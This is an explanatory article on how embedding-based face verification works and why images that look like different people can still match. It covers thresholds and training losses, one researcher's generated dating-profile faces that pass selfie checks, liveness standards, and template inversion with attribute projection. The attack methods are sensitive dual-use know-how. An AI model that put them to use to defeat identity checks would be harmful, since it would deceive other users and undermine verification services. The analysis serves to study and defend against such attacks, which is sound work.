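# Face verification by feature vector: why images that look like different people can match

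## How a face verification system decides that two photographs match

Face verification is the task of deciding whether two photographs show the same person. A phone does this when its owner looks at the lock screen, and a border gate does it when a traveller presents a passport and faces the camera. Someone claims to be a particular user, and the system checks one new image against one stored record. Face identification, by contrast, searches a gallery of many people for one face.

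A face verification system usually stores a face as a list of numbers called an embedding. A neural network computes this embedding, typically 128 or 512 numbers long, from an image of the face. The system keeps the embedding from the user's first photograph as the enrolled template. It runs every later image through the same network and accepts the image if its embedding is close enough to the template. Because the system compares only embeddings, it reports a match whenever they are close enough, even if the images look like different people. This can happen by chance or because someone built one of the images for that purpose.

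### From photograph to vector

Suppose a user enrols with a phone picture that shows her face, her shoulders and some of the kitchen behind her. The system first has to find the face. *Generalized Attacks on Face Verification Systems* (Nazari, Branco and Jourdan, 2023) describes the usual method, in which a detector (often MTCNN, a small cascade of neural networks) draws a box around the face. The system ignores everything outside the box. If the detector finds no face, the process stops.

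Next, the system aligns the face by cropping and rescaling it, and in many designs also rotating it, so that the eyes and mouth fall in roughly the same places every time. Many research models expect a crop of 112 by 112 pixels. The Google system described in *FaceNet* (Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin, 2015) used tight crops with only scaling and shifting, but its accuracy still depended on the crop. On Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a standard test set of about 13,000 photographs, it classified 98.87% of pairs correctly with a fixed central crop and 99.63% when a separate face detector supplied the crop, which eliminated about two thirds of the errors without any change to the network.

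The network then computes the embedding, and a last step divides this vector by its length. Each face becomes a point on a sphere of radius one, in 128 dimensions for the original FaceNet and 512 for the version that Nazari and colleagues used. Embeddings therefore differ only in direction. No single coordinate represents a feature such as the width of the nose or the colour of the eyes.

Comparison is the cheap part. Some systems compute the straight-line distance between the two points, and others compute the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for vectors at a right angle. Holikov, Donets and colleagues, in *Analysis of the Influence of Cosine Distance Threshold Values*, use a third measure, the cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine. For vectors u and v of length one, these are the same measurement in different units:

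‖u − v‖² = ‖u‖² + ‖v‖² − 2 u·v = 2 − 2 cos θ

where θ is the angle between them. Take a distance of 1.132. Its square is 1.281, so the cosine is 1 − 1.281/2, or 0.36, and the angle is about 69 degrees. A system that accepts distances up to 1.132 and a system that accepts cosines from 0.36 upward apply the same rule.

Some papers report squared distances without drawing attention to it, which can mislead readers. Schroff and colleagues use squared distance, so the threshold of 1.242 that they found best for LFW corresponds to a cosine of 0.38. A reader who took 1.242 for an unsquared distance would get a cosine of 0.23, a much looser threshold.

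| Threshold | As reported | Plain distance | Cosine | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schroff and colleagues, example pairs | 1.1 (squared) | 1.049 | 0.45 | 63° |
| Nazari and colleagues | 1.055 (plain) | 1.055 | 0.44 | 64° |
| Schroff and colleagues, LFW | 1.242 (squared) | 1.114 | 0.38 | 68° |
| Worked example above | 1.132 (plain) | 1.132 | 0.36 | 69° |

Two embeddings can point more than 60 degrees apart and still count as the same face. Whether that threshold is too loose depends on how far apart training places the embeddings of different people.

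### How training shapes the space

FaceNet's training works on three photographs at a time: an anchor a, a second photograph p of the same person, and a photograph n of somebody else. Writing f(x) for the embedding of image x, Schroff and colleagues wanted every such triplet to satisfy

‖f(a) − f(p)‖² + α < ‖f(a) − f(n)‖²

with a margin α of 0.2. The triplet loss, the quantity that training drives down, adds up the shortfalls:

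L = Σ max(0, ‖f(a) − f(p)‖² − ‖f(a) − f(n)‖² + α)

The condition holds when the same-person cosine exceeds the different-person cosine by more than 0.1. If the anchor has a cosine of 0.50 with the other photograph of the same person and 0.45 with the stranger, the squared distances are 1.0 and 1.1, and their difference is 0.1 short of the required 0.2. Training then adjusts the network's weights so that p moves toward the anchor and n moves away. Once the condition holds, the triplet adds nothing to the loss and no longer affects the weights.

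Most triplets satisfy the condition early on, so whether training makes progress depends on which triplets are chosen. Schroff and colleagues searched batches of around 1,800 images for images of other people that were hard to distinguish from the anchor. Training on the hardest ones could make the network give the same output for every image, so they favoured those that were farther from the anchor than p was but still inside the margin. They trained on 100 to 200 million face crops of about 8 million people.

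The triplet loss only compares distances with each other. Cosines of 0.90 for two photographs of the same person and 0.75 for two of different people satisfy it, and so do cosines of 0.30 and 0.15. Training therefore doesn't set a threshold between "same" and "different", and engineers have to find one afterwards by measurement.

Later methods mostly dropped the triplets. As Nazari and colleagues summarise the change, CosFace and ArcFace combine a softmax loss, the ordinary loss for sorting things into classes, with a penalty for a margin. During training each known person j has a reference direction on the sphere, which training adjusts along with the network. For a photograph of person y, let θ_j be the angle between its embedding and the reference direction of person j. The loss is

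L = −log [ exp(s·g(θ_y)) / ( exp(s·g(θ_y)) + Σ exp(s·cos θ_j) ) ]

where the sum runs over everyone except y, and s is a constant that stretches the narrow range of the cosine. With g(θ) = cos θ this is a plain softmax on the sphere, and the loss is already low once the photograph lies clearly nearer to its own person's direction than to any other. The margin makes the task artificially harder. CosFace, from 2018, subtracts a constant from the cosine: g(θ) = cos θ − m. ArcFace, published a year later, adds a constant to the angle: g(θ) = cos(θ + m). With m at 0.5 radians, a photograph that lies 40 degrees from its person's direction incurs the loss of one that lies about 69 degrees away, so training keeps pulling it inward long after a plain softmax would have left it alone. The result is tighter clusters with wider gaps.

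AdaFace (2022) varies the margin with image quality, which it estimates roughly from the length of the feature vector before normalisation. It gives hard examples more weight when the image is good and less when the image is so poor that the identity may be unrecoverable, because training on such images would push the network to rely on something other than the face.

After training, developers discard the reference directions. The users of a real system were almost never in the training set, so developers assume that a network that separates millions of known faces will also separate new ones.

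These losses use labels that record who is in each training photograph, not human judgements of resemblance. By design, training pushes apart the feature vectors of two strangers whom everybody confuses, and pulls together those of two photographs of one person that nobody would pair, taken decades apart in different light. Resemblance to the human eye therefore affects training only indirectly, to the extent that it helps sort the training photographs by person. Because the losses act only on these photographs, they do not directly constrain where the network places an image of a kind that was never among them.

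### Setting the threshold

Two error rates describe a verification system. The false match rate (FMR) is the share of pairs of different people that the system accepts, and some papers call it the false acceptance rate. The false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of pairs of the same person that it rejects. For a threshold τ on the cosine:

FMR(τ) = (different-person pairs with cosine ≥ τ) / (all different-person pairs)

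FNMR(τ) = (same-person pairs with cosine < τ) / (all same-person pairs)

Raising the threshold τ lowers the false match rate (FMR) and raises the false non-match rate (FNMR). The usual procedure is to choose a tolerable FMR, score a large number of different-person pairs, and set the threshold so that exactly that share of them is accepted as matches. That threshold then determines the FNMR. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) follows this procedure in its standing public test, the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE). For the false-match table in *FRTE Demographics*, NIST sets the threshold separately for each algorithm so that the overall FMR is 0.00003, or 3 in 100,000.

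Measuring a low FMR takes many pairs. Nazari and colleagues set their threshold of 1.055 for an FMR of 0.001, using 1,100 pairs of different people. That rate allows only about one false match in the sample, so one unusually similar pair could have moved the threshold. Schroff and colleagues used far more pairs, from 100,000 by 100,000 images in each of five test splits. At the same FMR of 0.001, their main 128-dimensional model accepted 87.9% of same-person pairs, an FNMR of 12.1%.

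Current figures are much lower than those from 2015, even at much stricter settings. The table below gives NIST's results as Neurotechnology's *FRTE 1:1 Verification* restated them on October 19, 2026. Neurotechnology sells face recognition and has an algorithm in the ranking, but it reports competitors' results that beat its own. The median covers the developers with a result in each test.

| Comparison | FMR | Best FNMR | Median FNMR |
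|---|---|---|---|
| Mugshot with mugshot | 1 in 100,000 | 0.20% | 0.44% |
| Mugshots 12 or more years apart | 1 in 100,000 | 0.19% | 0.61% |
| Visa photo with border photo | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.14% | 0.78% |
| The same, heads turned 45° or more apart | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.24% | 3.85% |
| Border photo with border photo | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.28% | 4.70% |
| Border photo with kiosk photo | 1 in 100,000 | 3.34% | 13.17% |

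Biometric Update's *NIST FRTE 1:1 face verification results reveal wide accuracy gaps across applications*, which covers NIST's updates of October 6 and November 6, 2026, supports the mugshot figure, listing four developers tied at 0.20%. The leading border and kiosk figures are less certain. Biometric Update's *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*, which covers the September 1 edition, listed a border-to-border leader at 0.16% and a kiosk leader at 0.53%, but the October restatement gives neither as the best result.

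The rows differ because of the photographs. Kiosk cameras work unattended, many of their pictures show the face from a steep angle, and some cut part of it off. With the median algorithm, a kiosk set to allow one false match in 100,000 would turn away 13 of every 100 genuine travellers. This gives the operator a reason to loosen the threshold, but doing so lets in more strangers. From November 30, 2026, developers new to NIST's identification tests must have an algorithm with an FNMR of at most 2.5% at one false match in a million on the visa-border comparison, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation*. About seven in ten of the algorithms with a published result meet this requirement.

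Holikov and colleagues, reviewing earlier work, report that the best threshold for one set of photographs often differs from the best threshold for another, partly because of differences in lighting and in the mix of people. For its demographic study, NIST (2019) chose a threshold that gave an FMR of 0.00003 on mugshots and applied it to every group it compared. A deployed system likewise uses one preset threshold for everyone. The FMR in a product's specification was measured on the vendor's test photographs and may not hold for others.

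### The acceptance region

A given template t matches every embedding v on the unit sphere for which v·t ≥ τ. These embeddings form a cap centred on t, called the acceptance region. At a threshold of 0.36, the cap extends 69 degrees from its centre in every direction. On a globe with the template at the North Pole, it would extend to 21 degrees north, roughly the latitude of Mecca, and cover 32% of the Earth's surface.

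In 512 dimensions, the same cap covers almost none of the sphere. The cosine between t and a random direction is the random vector's coordinate along t. The squares of its 512 coordinates add up to 1, so each square averages 1/512, and a typical coordinate has a size of about 1/√512, or 0.044. Random directions are therefore nearly always close to perpendicular. A cosine of 0.36 is about eight standard deviations from zero, and the exact share of the sphere inside the cap is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷. If eight billion people had one embedding each, scattered evenly over the sphere, about 600 pairs would match.

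Real faces of different people match far more often than evenly scattered points would. Nazari and colleagues used a stricter threshold, a cosine of 0.44, and one different-person pair in a thousand still passed. Evenly scattered points would pass at a rate of about 2 × 10⁻²⁶. The one-in-a-thousand estimate is rough because it rests on so few pairs, but sampling error can't explain a difference of 23 orders of magnitude. Embeddings of real faces are concentrated in a small part of the sphere, and more densely in some places than in others.

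Evenly scattered points would produce a false match rate of 0.001 at that threshold in about 45 dimensions, which gives a crude measure of how small a part of the sphere the embeddings occupy. This summarizes only one number, and real embeddings surely do not form a neat 45-dimensional sphere inside the larger one. But it fits with what Schroff and colleagues found when they varied the length of FaceNet's embeddings. With 64, 128, 256 and 512 numbers, the network accepted between 85.6% and 87.9% of same-person pairs, and the differences were statistically insignificant.

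The cap around a user's template covers a tiny fraction of the sphere, even though it extends 69 degrees from the template in every direction. Photographs of the user fall in part of the cap, but any other image whose feature vector falls inside it also matches, whatever the image looks like. The caps of different users can also overlap considerably, even when their templates are at a right angle to each other.

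### Same person, same look, same side of the threshold

Two images can be related in three ways that are easily confused. They may show the same person, they may look to human observers as if they do (perceptual identity), or their embeddings may lie within the threshold.

Whether two images show the same person depends on who stood in front of the camera, so if images A and B show the same person, and B and C do, then A and C do as well. Matches based on a threshold don't always follow this rule. For example, if three embeddings lie on one great circle at 0, 60 and 120 degrees and the threshold is 69 degrees, the first matches the second and the second matches the third, but the first and third are 120 degrees apart and don't match.

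When one person's photograph fades slowly into another's, the embedding changes without jumps, because a small enough change in the pixels makes only a small change in the output. With enough steps, each frame matches the next, from the first person to the second. No threshold can therefore make images in that sequence match if, and only if, they show the same person. A threshold can still work very well on ordinary photographs, because they mostly form clusters with space between them and people rarely submit images that fall in the gaps.

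Whether two photographs look like the same person (perceptual identity) can differ both from whether they show the same person and from whether the system matches them. People can mistake identical twins for one person, or fail to see that photographs of a man at 20 and at 70 show the same man. Observers also disagree with each other, so finding out what an image "looks like" takes an experiment with people.

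The false match rate (FMR) and false non-match rate (FNMR) compare the system's decisions with whether the photographs show the same person. They don't take human perception into account. The identity labels used to calculate these rates can be wrong. Schroff and colleagues examined the 13 same-person pairs that FaceNet had rejected on LFW and found that five were mislabelled. At very low FMRs, a single mislabelled image can change the shape of the curve that plots one error rate against the other.

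### Photographs that exist and images that could

An FMR of one in a million sounds like a property of the system, as if one image in a million could get past it. It is really an average over a particular collection of pairs. Write D for that collection:

FMR(τ) = probability that cos(f(x), f(y)) ≥ τ, for a pair (x, y) drawn at random from D

The false match rate depends on D, the pairs of photographs being compared, even when the network and threshold stay the same. For its false-match table, NIST compares high-quality frontal portraits of two people of the same sex, age group and region of birth. This is a harder test than pairing people at random because, according to NIST, false positives arise mainly from anatomical similarity. It is also a sensible way to predict what happens when one person tries to use another's passport.

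An image unlike anything in D contributes nothing to the average. Even if some possible picture would match half of all enrolled users, it would not affect the FMR if nobody had ever taken or made it. A stranger who holds up his own face is something like a random draw, but a person who computes an image to land inside a particular cap is not, so the one-in-a-million rate has no bearing on that person's odds of success.

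Many different images share the same embedding because there are far more possible images than possible embeddings. An aligned crop of 112 by 112 pixels with three colour values per pixel consists of 37,632 numbers, while its embedding has 512. If each colour value takes one of 256 levels, there are 2 to the power 301,056 possible crops. An embedding of 512 numbers at 32 bits each can take at most 2 to the power 16,384 values. On average, at least 2 to the power 284,672 different crops therefore share each embedding exactly, and even more match because their embeddings only need to fall within the same cap. Schroff and colleagues found that FaceNet could use even smaller embeddings, storing each in 128 bytes without loss of accuracy.

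An embedding of length one has 511 degrees of freedom, so the pixels of any given photograph can be changed slightly in at least 37,121 independent ways without changing the embedding, to a first approximation.

The designers wanted much of this sharing. Pictures of the user under a lamp and by a window should produce nearly the same vector, and so should sharp and coarse versions of the same picture. If the system gave every distinct image a vector far from all the others, it would reject the user each time she moved her head. FaceNet accepted 86.4% of same-person pairs when the images had 65,536 pixels, and still accepted 79.5% at 6,400 pixels, about a tenth as many. At 1,600 pixels, the rate fell to 37.8%.

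The count includes an astronomical number of crops, but nearly all of them are coloured static, which a face detector would discard at the first step. Counting can't show whether the rest include clear pictures of a face that anyone would take for somebody else's, so someone has to search for them.

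## A profile photograph of someone else that verifies with the user's own face

Some dating services give users a badge if they take a selfie inside the app and it matches their profile pictures. Other users treat the badge as a sign that the person in the pictures is the person behind the account. Suppose the profile pictures came from an image generator and show somebody who looks nothing like the account holder, but whose embedding is close to hers. When she takes a genuine selfie, the service compares the vectors and gives her the badge. Sarda (2022), in *Face Verification Bypass*, tried to make such pictures to match her own face.

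In this attack, the user shows the camera their real face, and the stored picture is the altered one. In the more familiar attack, the stored picture is genuine and someone holds a mask, a printout or an altered image up to the camera. The distance between two feature vectors is the same in either order, so a generated picture close enough to a selfie to match it will also match when the generated picture is stored and the selfie comes from the camera.

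Here the account holder is using her own account, and the people deceived are those who look at the profile and judge the photograph by eye. The deception works only if the network matches the two faces while human observers see two different people, so an experiment has to establish both.

### The experiment

Sarda used 310 photographs of her own face, taken over four years in varying light and from different angles. The other identities came from FairFace, a racially balanced set of 108,501 face photographs, and she treated each photograph as a separate user. Her verification system was modeled on FaceNet and used a ready-made network with 128-dimensional embeddings. It accepted a pair of photographs if the straight-line distance between their embeddings was below 0.7, which for vectors of length one corresponds to a cosine of 0.755 and an angle of 41 degrees.

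Sarda first tried to make the faces with StyleGAN, a generative adversarial network. Its generator produces images, its discriminator learns to distinguish them from real photographs, and each improves by competing with the other. She trained StyleGAN further on her own photographs and froze the first four layers of the discriminator to keep the results from becoming too similar. Most of the faces passed verification, but they looked like her rather than like someone else.

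She then switched to StarGAN v2, which redraws a source image in the style of a reference image. She trained it for about ten hours on the part of FairFace that her verification system didn't use. For five of the eight faces in her main StarGAN results, the source was a photograph of her and the reference was a photograph of a stranger, while the other three used photographs of her for both. She also used StarGAN to make three faces of the opposite gender. As she describes the training, neither generator received feedback from the verification network. She measured the faces' embeddings only after making them.

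Sarda compared each face with two of her photographs:

| Generated faces | Number | Distance to first photograph | Distance to second photograph | Below 0.7 for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN | 5 | 0.46–0.70 | 0.40–0.70 | 4 |
| StarGAN v2 | 8 | 0.45–0.72 | 0.36–0.67 | 7 |
| StarGAN v2, gender switched | 3 | 0.68–0.75 | 0.60–0.63 | 1 |

All 16 faces matched the second photograph, and 12 also matched the first. The four that didn't match the first were two of the three gender-switched faces, one StyleGAN face and one ordinary StarGAN face. Sarda describes the two gender-switched faces as passing "depending on the angle and lighting", but counts the other two as failures. She also reports that some of her generated images passed the photo checks of the dating services Bumble and Tinder in 2022.

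The choice of photograph made a large difference. Fifteen of the 16 faces were closer to the second photograph, and the average distance was 0.51 for the second and 0.61 for the first. One StarGAN face was 0.59 from one photograph and 0.36 from the other. A user who can retake her selfie needs only one that is close enough, so the looser count of 16 out of 16 is arguably the relevant one for the dating scenario.

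The choice of both photographs may also have favoured a match. *Meta-LoRA* (2025), a paper on generating pictures of a particular person, warns that comparing a generated face with the photograph used to make it inflates the similarity, because recognition embeddings are sensitive to a shared pose or gaze. It instead averages the similarity over other real photographs of the person in different poses. Sarda had 310 photographs to choose from, but she doesn't report whether the two she used were also sources for the generated faces.

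### What a distance below 0.7 means here

Comparing thresholds across networks requires a false match rate (FMR), and Sarda gives none for 0.7. Her threshold is therefore not necessarily stricter than those discussed earlier, although it corresponds to an angle of 41 degrees and they correspond to 63 to 69 degrees. She also does not give the distances between real photographs of herself, which would show whether 0.6 is typical or unusual for two pictures of her.

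One of her preliminary tests suggests that her system may have been rather permissive. She compared a photograph of herself with 1,000 FairFace identities and found at least one stranger who passed. At an FMR of 1 in 10,000, the highest that current US government guidance allows, a search of that size would turn up a match only about one time in ten. This is weak evidence, as it comes from one face.

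When she rebuilt the database from FairFace's entire training portion for the same test, the stranger who had passed now failed. This doesn't fit the system she describes. With a fixed network and threshold, the distance between two embeddings depends only on those two images, so adding thousands of other people to the database can't change whether the two match.

Something else must have changed, and Sarda doesn't identify it. Perhaps the system looked for the nearest enrolled identity instead of checking only the claimed one, in which case a larger database would contain more identities that could match instead. That would be closer to identification than to verification, but it wouldn't affect the distances in her tables. Or perhaps she adjusted the network to each database. That would have changed the embeddings, so the distances would hold only for the version of the network that produced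 them.

### Measuring "looks different"

Sarda had no human raters. To find the faces that looked least like her, she used the Mahalanobis distance, which adjusts for how much the data vary in each direction:

d(x, y)² = (x − y)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − y)

Here x and y are embeddings and Σ is a covariance matrix, which records how the 128 numbers vary together. Suppose photographs of one person typically vary by 0.10 along one direction and by 0.01 along another. A shift of 0.05 then counts as 0.5 in the first direction and 5 in the second. Sarda looked for faces with a small ordinary distance to her photographs, so they would pass verification, and a large Mahalanobis distance, so they would look different.

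Using the same 128 numbers for both measures is a problem. The pixels affect the Mahalanobis distance only through the embedding, so images with the same embedding have the same distance to any other image. If a generated picture of an elderly man had exactly the same embedding as one of Sarda's selfies, it would be the most striking success her experiment could have had, but its Mahalanobis distance from her would be the same as the selfie's.

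In her own data, the second measure adds little. Across the 16 faces, the Mahalanobis distance has a correlation of 0.91 with the average of the two ordinary distances. The five faces with a Mahalanobis distance above 18 are also the five farthest from her photographs by the ordinary measure, and only one of them passed against both photographs. The faces that counted as looking different were mostly the ones closest to being rejected.

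The scale also lacks a reference point, because Sarda gives no Mahalanobis distances for real photographs of herself, but we can estimate a rough one from the formula. If she computed Σ from her 310 photographs and measured from their average, those photographs would typically be about √128, or 11, from it. A new photograph of her would be farther away, at around 15 if the embeddings follow a normal distribution, because 310 photographs are not many for estimating variation in 128 dimensions. The gender-switched faces are farther still, at 18 to 20, but ten of the other 13 are no farther than a new photograph would be, so even by this measure they could pass for ordinary pictures of her.

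Work on other face-generation tasks has had the same problem. *Meta-LoRA* notes that recognition networks learn mainly to tell people apart, so their embeddings tend to miss some of the finer details of a face. *LAFR* (2025), which restores degraded face photographs, tested rewarding ArcFace similarity during training. The ArcFace-based score improved, but the perceptual and structural quality of the images got worse. The paper calls this "metric leakage" and uses ArcFace only for evaluation. Sarda didn't train on the embedding, but she used it to decide both whether a face matched and whether it looked different.

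In an independent test, people would look at pairs of pictures and judge whether both show the same person. Some pairs would combine a generated face with a real photograph of Sarda. Others would combine two real photographs of her taken years apart, or a photograph of her with one of a similar-looking stranger. These would show how often people misjudge ordinary photographs. *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* (Kim, Paik and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger experiment with a similar aim, which used a separate classifier to check the visible gender or race of the generated faces. *AlignFace* (2026) offers a face similarity measure built on human perception.

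Without such a test, the claim that Sarda's images look like other people rests mostly on her own judgement. The claim is most plausible for the gender-switched faces, all three of which matched at least one of her photographs. A few good examples are enough to show that such images exist, and these are reasonable candidates. We can't estimate how common such images are without knowing how many faces she generated and how she picked the 16 in her tables, and she reports neither. Even with those details, results from one user wouldn't be enough, because embeddings are spread unevenly over the sphere and a different-looking match may be much easier to find for one person than for another.

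### What a liveness check establishes

Many services that verify faces remotely also run a liveness check. The international standard ISO/IEC 30107-1 (2023) defines liveness detection as measuring a person's anatomy or reactions to determine whether a sample comes from a living person present at the point of capture. The signs include how skin and blood absorb light, how the iris reacts to light, the pulse, and movements made in response to a cue. Such a check can detect a printed photograph, a mask or a video on a screen.

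In Sarda's scenario, a living person shows her own face to the camera, so the check should pass her, and it would be right to. The check examines the selfie, while the deception is in the profile picture. The ISO/IEC standard covers only attacks at the capture device and notes that detection methods can't infer a person's intent. It also explicitly excludes images that someone has manipulated to match two or more people and submitted at enrolment.

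NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) set requirements for services that establish a person's real-world identity. Face comparison must have an FMR of at most 1 in 10,000 and a false non-match rate (FNMR) of at most 1 in 100. Services that collect faces remotely must also check for a live person, and in testing the system must accept fewer than 7% of impostors' attempts to fool it.

Even for attacks at the camera, that 7% applies only to the kinds of attack tested. Part 3 of the ISO/IEC (2023) standard, which governs these tests, warns that error rates measured on one set of attack objects can't be assumed for another. It gives the example of a system that catches 90% of attacks because it always stops nine of ten kinds of attack but never the tenth, so an attacker who discovers that kind can always get through.

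Match Group's *First-of-Its-Kind Face Check Technology Helps Confirm Users Are Real* (2025) describes a short video selfie that Tinder uses to check both that the user is physically present and that the face matches one in the profile photographs. By October 2025 this was mandatory for new users in seven countries and in California. Sarda's 2022 results do not show how well it works. But a user with a generated profile picture would pass the presence check because she really is there, so catching her would depend on comparing her face with the photographs or on some other check of the photographs themselves.

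NIST's guidelines require services to analyse all submitted images for signs of manipulation, and advise them to look for traces of generative AI as well. They also require the reference picture for automated face comparison to come from the applicant's identity evidence, such as a driving licence, or from authoritative records, so a picture that the user made herself isn't supposed to become the template. A dating service could adopt the second rule and compare the selfie with a licence. It would then know who the user is, but it would still have to decide whether the pictures on her profile look like her. If it did so by comparing embeddings, a generated picture could pass that check.

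## Generating a different-looking face from an embedding

Sarda made her faces first and measured their embeddings afterwards, but the process can also start with an embedding. Given the embedding, or template, that a verification system stores for a user, a second neural network can generate a photograph whose own embedding is nearly the same. Researchers call this template inversion. They first studied it to find out what a thief could learn from a stolen database of templates, and it has since been used to choose, within limits, what a matching face looks like.

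### Turning an embedding back into a photograph

Developers can generate a face from an embedding without mathematically inverting the recognition network. They run a large collection of public face photographs through the network and store each photograph with its embedding. They then train a generator to turn each embedding into an image that resembles the original photograph. This needs only the recognition network's outputs, so it works in the black-box setting, where developers can't access the network's internal weights. If they have white-box access to the weights, they can also train the generator directly to make the new image's embedding match the one it started from.

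Mai, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *On the Reconstruction of Face Images from Deep Face Templates*, built a generator called NbNet to invert FaceNet embeddings. It expands the embedding in stages into a 160×160-pixel image. On LFW, with the cosine similarity threshold set at 0.51 for a false match rate of 1 in 1,000, 95.20% of the reconstructions matched the photograph that the embedding came from, but only 58.05% matched a different photograph of the same person. On FRGC, a harder set of photographs, the rates were 73.76% and 38.39%.

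Geometry explains most of the gap between the two rates. Suppose a reconstruction lies 28 degrees from its source, and another photograph of the same person lies 56 degrees from that source in an unrelated direction. Both match the source at a threshold of 0.51, but the cosine between them is cos 28° × cos 56°, or 0.49, so they don't match each other. A reconstruction is made to match one embedding, so how well it matches the person's other photographs depends on how close they are to that embedding.

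Services can't protect templates the way they protect passwords. Mai and colleagues point out that two photographs of one person never give exactly the same embedding, and that a standard cipher turns a tiny change in its input into a completely different output. The system therefore has to decrypt the template before comparing it.

Later generators produced better pictures. In *The Many-faced God*, Tan, Zhou and Li (2021) used a generative adversarial network, and over 90% of its reconstructions passed verification on each of four recognition models. One of these, a 128-dimensional FaceNet, had a distance threshold of 1.28. If that distance is unsquared, as the paper's definition suggests, the threshold corresponds to a cosine similarity of only 0.18, which is very permissive.

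*Breaking High Confidence* (Kim, Paik and colleagues, 2026) lists the success rates of other methods on LFW. At an FMR of 1 in 1,000, four white-box methods reached between 94.90% and 96.48%, and a high-resolution black-box method from 2026 reached 94.35%. NbNet's 95.20% falls within the white-box range, but the methods attacked different recognition networks, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable.

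The pictures have changed far more. NbNet's pictures tend to be blurry, whereas Arc2Face, a generator from 2024, produces sharp faces of 512 by 512 pixels. Inversion precision has also improved. In *Breaking High Confidence*, it was 0.8809 for a retrained NbNet and 0.9782 for a new generator called SPNet. If this is the average cosine between the input embedding and the generated face's embedding, the error fell from about 28 degrees to 12.

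### What the embedding fixes and what the generator invents

Training pulls the embeddings of one person's photographs together, so an embedding keeps little information about lighting, angle or expression. The generator has to supply these, along with the hair, the background and many other details.

How it does so depends on its training. Let x be a training photograph, f(x) its embedding and g(v) the image that the generator produces for an embedding v. If training minimises the squared difference between pixels, the best the generator can do is

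g(v) = E[ x | f(x) = v ]

which is the average of all the photographs that share the embedding v. Where these photographs agree, perhaps around the eyes, the average is sharp. Where they disagree it is a smear. The loss that trains SPNet uses absolute differences, for which the best answer is the median of each pixel, and the effect is similar.

Arc2Face avoids the averaging because it is a diffusion model. It starts from an image of random noise and removes the noise step by step, guided by the embedding. Different starting noise gives a different photograph, perhaps with another expression and background. One embedding can therefore produce any number of photographs, and if the generator is accurate, they all match the same template.

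The generator's training data also affect the faces it produces. Kim and colleagues, in *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* (2025), tried an inverter built on StyleGAN and found that almost all of its faces looked like white men, whichever group the embeddings represented. The embeddings carried information about race that the generator did not reproduce. Kim and colleagues suspect that the inverter was a poor fit for embeddings scaled to length one. The inverter's developers had also reported trouble with Asian, Black and older faces.

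The original image doesn't have to show a face. Kim and colleagues generated faces to match photographs of flowers and squares of random pixels. On two open recognition networks, between 12% and 58% of the faces made for flowers matched, and between 61% and 92% of those made for random pixels, depending on the network and the generator. A face detector would normally discard a picture of a flower before it reached the network, so these matches don't provide a way to unlock a phone, but they show how much of the face can come from the generator.

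There are two ways to make a matching face look different. One is to keep the embedding and change the generator's noise, which varies the details the generator adds. The other is to generate a face from another embedding inside the acceptance region. If the generator takes a person's gender from the embedding, changing the gender requires a different embedding, because new noise won't affect it.

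### Faces that share an attribute

Generating a matching face of the other gender requires an embedding that decodes to a face of that gender and is still close enough to the target to match. To describe where such embeddings lie, Kim and colleagues conjecture that the embeddings of faces sharing an attribute, such as being male, include nearly all of a smaller sphere inside the embedding sphere.

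A plane through the centre of a globe cuts its surface along a great circle, such as the equator. Similarly, a k-dimensional subspace through the centre of a 512-dimensional sphere cuts it along a lower-dimensional sphere, or subsphere. The conjecture is that some attributes each have a subsphere where a randomly chosen point will very probably decode to a face with that attribute.

The researchers looked for these subspheres with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. They used the embeddings of 45,986 photographs of men and 40,758 of women from FairFace. For racial groups, they used between 115,021 and 2.1 million photographs from another dataset. They turned the main directions into faces, blended the directions, and checked whether the blends still showed the attribute.

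If men's faces fill such a subsphere, as conjectured, the embedding opposite to a man's should usually decode to a man as well, because any subspace that contains a direction also contains its opposite. Gender would then have to be something that many quite different directions have in common, rather than a single axis with men at one end and women at the other.

Blends for race, glasses and baldness mostly kept the attribute, but some blends for children under ten didn't look like children, and blends for hats had similar problems. Kim and colleagues give two possible reasons. The training photographs contained few children, so neither network had learned much about them. Recognition networks also learn to ignore age, since they must match photos of a person taken decades apart, and an attribute the network ignores is unlikely to have its own region. The second reason would also apply to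 hats.

### Why the chosen face still matches

Kim and colleagues project the target's embedding onto the attribute subsphere to find the nearest point there, then generate a face from that point. If the conjecture holds, the face has the attribute. Whether it also matches the target depends on how far the projection moved the embedding.

Let U be a random point on the unit sphere in d dimensions, and let PU be its perpendicular projection onto a k-dimensional subspace. The nearest point on the subsphere is PU divided by its length. For a perpendicular projection, U · PU = ‖PU‖², so the cosine of the angle θ between U and that nearest point is

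cos θ = U · PU / ‖PU‖ = ‖PU‖

Now rotate the coordinates so that the subspace consists of the first k axes. The projection keeps the first k coordinates of U and sets the others to zero, which gives

cos² θ = U₁² + U₂² + … + U_k²

Each square averages 1/d, as in the earlier calculation for random directions, so

E[cos² θ] = k/d

On an ordinary globe, where d is 3 and a great circle has k = 2, the average squared cosine is 2/3. In 512 dimensions, 128 directions capture a quarter of the squared length, so the typical cosine is √(128/512) = 0.5, which is an angle of 60 degrees. Kim and colleagues compare this with 70 degrees (a cosine of 0.342), which they describe as the upper end of many systems' thresholds. A system with that threshold would typically accept the projected embedding, even though it has lost three quarters of its squared length.

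Setting √(k/d) equal to the threshold τ gives k = dτ², the smallest k at which the average target reaches the threshold. For τ = 0.342 and d = 512, that is 60 dimensions, but only about half of all targets would match. The experiments used 100 dimensions, which raises the typical cosine to 0.44. Cos² θ follows a beta distribution with parameters k/2 and (d − k)/2, and its standard deviation at k = 100 is only about 0.025, so more than 99.9% of random targets would match.

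The derivation treats the target as a uniformly random point on the sphere, but real faces aren't spread evenly over it. This makes no difference for a subspace chosen at random, because randomly rotating the subspace has the same effect as randomly rotating the target. Kim and colleagues projected the embeddings of real photographs onto random subspheres, and the results matched the formula, as expected. They also found that real faces lay closer to subspheres built from face images than the formula predicts, whatever the number of dimensions.

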